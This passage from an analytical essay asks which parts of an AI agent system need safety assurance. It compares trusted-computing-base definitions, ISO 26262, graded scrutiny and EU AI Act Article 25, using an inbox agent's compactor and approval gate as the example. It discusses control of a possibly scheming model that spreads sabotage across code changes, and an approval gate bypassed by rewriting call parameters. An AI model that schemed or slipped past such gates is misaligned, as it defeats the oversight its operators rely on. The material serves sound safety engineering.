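Under the design-purpose account, the developer needs to tell only the people who manage costs and task performance. She reruns the task tests, and the agent may well pass them, because compaction can drop rules without lowering task scores. A defender of the account could reply that the standing instruction is on the list, so its owner should be told about changes to any part that handles it. This would work only if someone had already traced the instruction's path through the compactor.

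Under the causal-role account, she has to tell whoever maintains the safety argument. She also has to tell the gate's owner, because the gate will receive almost twice as many unconfirmed deletions. The easiest useful retest is to count how many summaries keep the instruction. About 40 summaries with each prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, while detecting the resulting rise in deletions would take about 1,600 sessions with each prompt.

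The quicker test depends on the fault tree being right. If the gate reads the summaries and fails half the time when the instruction is missing, the new probability of harm is about 0.30 instead of 0.03. Fifty whole sessions would probably reveal a rate that high, so the team should run some whole sessions too.

Under the either-route test, the result depends on what counts as a failure. If the prompt sets the standard, dropping a rule arguably stops being a failure after the change, so the compactor could come off the list even though the change made it more dangerous. If the team instead judges failure by the agent's safety requirement, the developer has the same duties as under the causal-role account.

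On the system-level view, she notifies everyone responsible for any constraint the change might affect, and the team repeats the whole-session tests. The team might also tell users if they rely on the agent to remember their rules.

RobotCorp's revalidation rule would require new tests after this change without anyone having to classify the compactor, because Barrett and colleagues apply the rule to any change in the scaffold. Until the inbox agent passed, it could suggest deletions but not carry them out, much as RobotCorp's agent can propose code but not merge it. But a new font in the display formatter is also a scaffold change, so a team that followed the rule literally would run the same tests for that.

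### The trusted computing base

A team can also redesign the system so that fewer parts matter. In computer security, the parts that must be correct are called the trusted computing base (TCB). One long-established definition of the TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. This resembles the design-purpose account because it identifies parts by their protective purpose, but it adds the causal condition that designers must build the system so that protection doesn't depend on trusting parts outside the TCB.

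Lampson and colleagues instead define the TCB as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a larger amount that "can misbehave without affecting security". If the inbox agent's gate uses the compactor's summaries to determine what the user confirmed, the compactor is in the TCB under this definition, although it isn't a protection mechanism.

Designers can keep the trusted computing base (TCB) small by separating the gathering of information from the checking of it. A system may have to search many databases to justify a request, but a simple algorithm can check the result, and only the checking has to be trusted. The system can also fetch a digitally signed message from an untrusted store, because checking the signature would reveal any tampering.

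The inbox agent could use the same method. When the user confirms a deletion, the interface would sign a record that identifies the message and send it to the gate. The compactor could still garble the conversation, but it couldn't forge a confirmation. If the record got lost, the gate would refuse a deletion the user wanted. Lampson and colleagues call this "fail-secure", meaning that a fault outside the TCB may block legitimate access but won't grant unauthorized access.

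Signed confirmations alone don't remove the compactor from the causal-role list, because the gate might still miss some routes to deletion. With the earlier figures, the compactor's effect on the probability of harm is 0.99 times the gate's failure rate. The gate now fails once in 20 times, and it would have to fail less than about once in 100 times for the compactor's effect to fall below the threshold of 0.01.

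### How agent designs divide trust

Accounts of agent systems differ widely in what they include in the trusted computing base (TCB). *Right to History* (2026) includes a small kernel that records and checks actions, but not the model, external tools or user interfaces. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, judges whether a part belongs in the TCB by what an attacker could undermine by compromising it, and includes the model's weights and system prompt. *Agent libOS* (2026) includes the person who approves an action, as well as the underlying storage and operating system.

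*Bounded Agents* (2026) puts the approval service and the audit store inside the assurance scope and excludes natural-language instructions from any source. The standing instruction would therefore have no authority, although all three tests in the first table include it. A user who wanted a binding rule would have to put it in the gate.

The accounts differ partly because they have different aims. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* points out that a system can be called secure only relative to a stated policy. A kernel that guarantees an accurate record of the agent's actions can be small, but if the agent deletes a mailbox, that record won't restore the mail.

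A boundary on a diagram can also hide dependencies on components outside it. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a gate that works with three existing scaffolds. Each approval covers one exact tool call, expires, and permits a limited number of uses. The gate accepts approvals only as events from the host software, so text in the conversation that claims the user approved something has no effect. The gate still relies on the scaffold to intercept calls, deliver approval events and protect the stored policy, and Zhang and colleagues stress that leaving the rest of the scaffold outside the trusted computing base (TCB) doesn't remove those dependencies.

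Because the gate refuses when in doubt, it also denied at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios in their tests. Rewriting a call's parameters could get past the gate's check on where data came from.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model inside the TCB enforces rules only with some probability, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. *AgentKernel* (2026) includes two model-based checkers in its TCB, acknowledges that nobody has measured how well they resist attack in this role, and asks whether ordinary code could replace one of them. *Trident* (2026) uses ordinary code to check every model output and keeps the model that reads untrusted data from influencing the policy.

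### Freedom from interference

Car makers have a related problem, because software for the brakes may share a processor with software for the radio. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest (ISO, 2018). Parts that need no ASIL get ordinary quality management.

Engineers can develop everything to the strictest level or keep parts at different levels and show that the less strict ones can't disturb the others. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* calls these "maximum ASIL" and "mixed ASIL" design. According to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026), safety functions that share a platform take the highest level unless engineers can show that they are independent in space and time, which roughly means that one function can't corrupt another's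 memory or use up its processing time. This isolation reduces verification work, but the isolation mechanism then needs assurance too. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026) warns that if protection relies only on trusted firmware, one firmware fault can undermine the whole safety model.

The standard's term for the required property is freedom from interference. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes its definition as the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could violate a safety requirement. A cascading failure occurs when one element's failure makes another fail. Haworth suspected that the wording didn't express exactly what its writers intended. Applied to an agent, the definition misses a compactor that drops a rule while meeting its specification, because the compactor hasn't failed and so hasn't started a cascade.

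Separation in space and time doesn't help with the compactor either. Even if a team gave it its own memory and processor, the model would still receive a summary without the rule. The compactor interferes through the text it passes on, so the team has to control what information one part accepts from another.

In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify five boundaries, which separate the agent from its users, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the environment. They argue for enforcing these boundaries in software instead of relying on instructions in a prompt. Most of the attacks they describe involve untrusted text gaining control over the agent. Compaction can instead remove a legitimate instruction, which a defence that only filters incoming text would miss.

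### What a team must show before leaving a part out

To leave a part out on the causal-role account, a team has to show that the part's worst behaviour, including behaviour that meets its specification, can't raise the hazard past the threshold. This usually requires evidence for four claims:

1. Every route from the part to the hazard passes through a check.
2. The check doesn't get the information it relies on from that part.
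3. If the part fails, the system refuses actions instead of taking wrong ones.
4. No single cause can defeat both the check and the separation between it and the part.

Car engineers use dependent failure analysis to look for such causes. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes the aim of this analysis as finding single events or causes that could invalidate a required independence. For the inbox agent, one such cause would be a faulty update to a code library that both the gate and the compactor use.

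*PerMIT* (2026) presents a design for protecting agents' memory, with machine-checked proofs that hold even if the models that read the memory behave like attackers. But the proofs assume that other parts work, such as the channel that distinguishes typed text from pasted text. They also don't cover confusion among values the user typed or approved. A team could therefore leave the models out of the assurance scope only for the dangers that the proofs cover.

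The display formatter passes the test for unconfirmed deletions as long as it has no permission to delete mail or record confirmations. The compactor doesn't pass yet because the gate misses too many deletions.

### Relying on a model without assuring it

RobotCorp relies on Google's base model but assures only its own configured instance. The design-purpose account permits this because Google supplies the model for general use, not to protect people who work beside robots. This is a poor reason, because one branch of RobotCorp's safety case depends on the claim that the model lacks the ability to scheme. Nobody designed that inability as a safeguard, so the account gives no reason to check it.

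On the causal-role account, the base model is clearly safety-relevant, because a model better at hiding sabotage would make harm more likely. RobotCorp may still rely on the base model without assuring it separately if tests of the configured instance are good enough, or if the other controls would work even with a hostile model.

Barrett and colleagues mostly rely on such controls, and they expect to drop the claim about inability from later versions of their case. Their code-oversight argument assumes an adversary that programs at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, can read the whole codebase and can spread an attack over many changes, but can't write to the systems that check the code. Physical limits on the robots provide a separate backstop. Nobody has gathered the evidence needed to show that these controls work. The case supports funding more development, but on the causal-role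 account it doesn't yet justify deployment.

The alternative is evidence from the supplier, which has to cover the buyer's hazard. RobotCorp counts any death or any loss above $10 million as unacceptable. Barrett and colleagues take "severe harm" in Google's safety case to mean more than $1 billion, so even a sound argument from Google could leave out most of the harms RobotCorp counts as unacceptable.

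Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose contracts between the layers of an agent system. If a layer's assumptions hold, it guarantees some property with a stated probability, and the next layer takes that guarantee as an assumption. Suppose the inbox agent's compactor keeps the standing instruction in 99% of sessions, and the model follows an instruction it can see in 99% of sessions. Both then work in about 98% of sessions (0.99 × 0.99). If the supplier tested the model only in short sessions, the model's 99% may not hold in long ones, and then the 98% would not hold either. Bensalem and colleagues list keeping such guarantees valid as an open problem when conditions drift.

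### Article 25(4)

European law gives some buyers a right to this kind of evidence. Article 25(4) of the AI Act, in the 2026 text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any third party that supplies an AI model, tool, service, component or process used or integrated in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

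This duty doesn't depend on whether the part is a safety component. If the inbox agent were a high-risk system, its developer would need an agreement with an outside supplier of the display formatter as well as with the model's supplier. But the agreement has to cover only what is "necessary", and the developer can't tell what is necessary for safety without knowing how each part could contribute to harm.

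The duty doesn't apply to third parties that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. A developer who took the compactor from an open-source project would therefore have no right to the project's test results and would have to produce their own.

Article 25(2) covers companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by changing its purpose. The original provider must then share documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

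Neither rule would help RobotCorp directly, because its robots are machinery and Article 25 isn't among the few articles that still apply directly to machinery.

### Including too much or too little

A scope that is too wide is easier to correct than one that is too narrow, which is a good reason to start with a wide scope. Tests of a harmless part keep showing no effect until the team drops it, but if the team leaves out the compactor, nobody collects the results that would justify adding it.

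But a wide scope requires a lot of testing. If the team makes 60 changes a month and runs 1,600 sessions after each, it needs 96,000 test sessions a month, many of them for fonts and layouts. A team with that much testing to do will probably start to skip tests, perhaps including the compactor's. It might also put off fixing the gate because every fix means another round of testing. Similarly, the more code a trusted base contains, the harder it is to be confident that all of it works.

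With graded scrutiny, a team can test some parts more than others instead of testing each part fully or not at all. Car makers do this with Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), and American nuclear plants do it with four categories. The inbox agent's team could use the following grades.

| Grade | Parts | What the team does after a change |
|---|---|---|
| High | Approval gate, email tool | Runs the full tests, including attempts to get round the gate, and lets the agent only suggest deletions until it passes |
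| Medium | Model, compactor, standing instruction | Checks that rules survive and that the model follows them, then runs about 50 whole sessions |
| Low | Monitor | Stages a suspicious deletion and checks for an alert |
| Basic | Response cache, display formatter | Runs ordinary software tests and checks for new permissions or connections |

The gate and the email tool get the highest grade because if either gets a deletion wrong, no later part can stop it. The monitor stays on the list because it could limit a longer series of deletions. The grades have to reflect the size of each part's effect and the severity of the harm, because a safety purpose alone doesn't show how much scrutiny a part needs.

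A part's grade also has to reflect which other parts rely on it. If the gate reads the compactor's summaries, the compactor needs the same grade as the gate. ISO lets engineers lower the level of each part when sufficiently independent parts redundantly meet the same safety requirement. Two approval gates could qualify, but not if both read the same summary. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) warns that badly allocating car software with different integrity levels can make a system less safe and less efficient.

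The check for new permissions and connections matters most for parts with the basic grade. If a developer adds an "approve" button to the display formatter, the formatter can send confirmations to the gate, so it should move to the highest grade before anyone uses the button.
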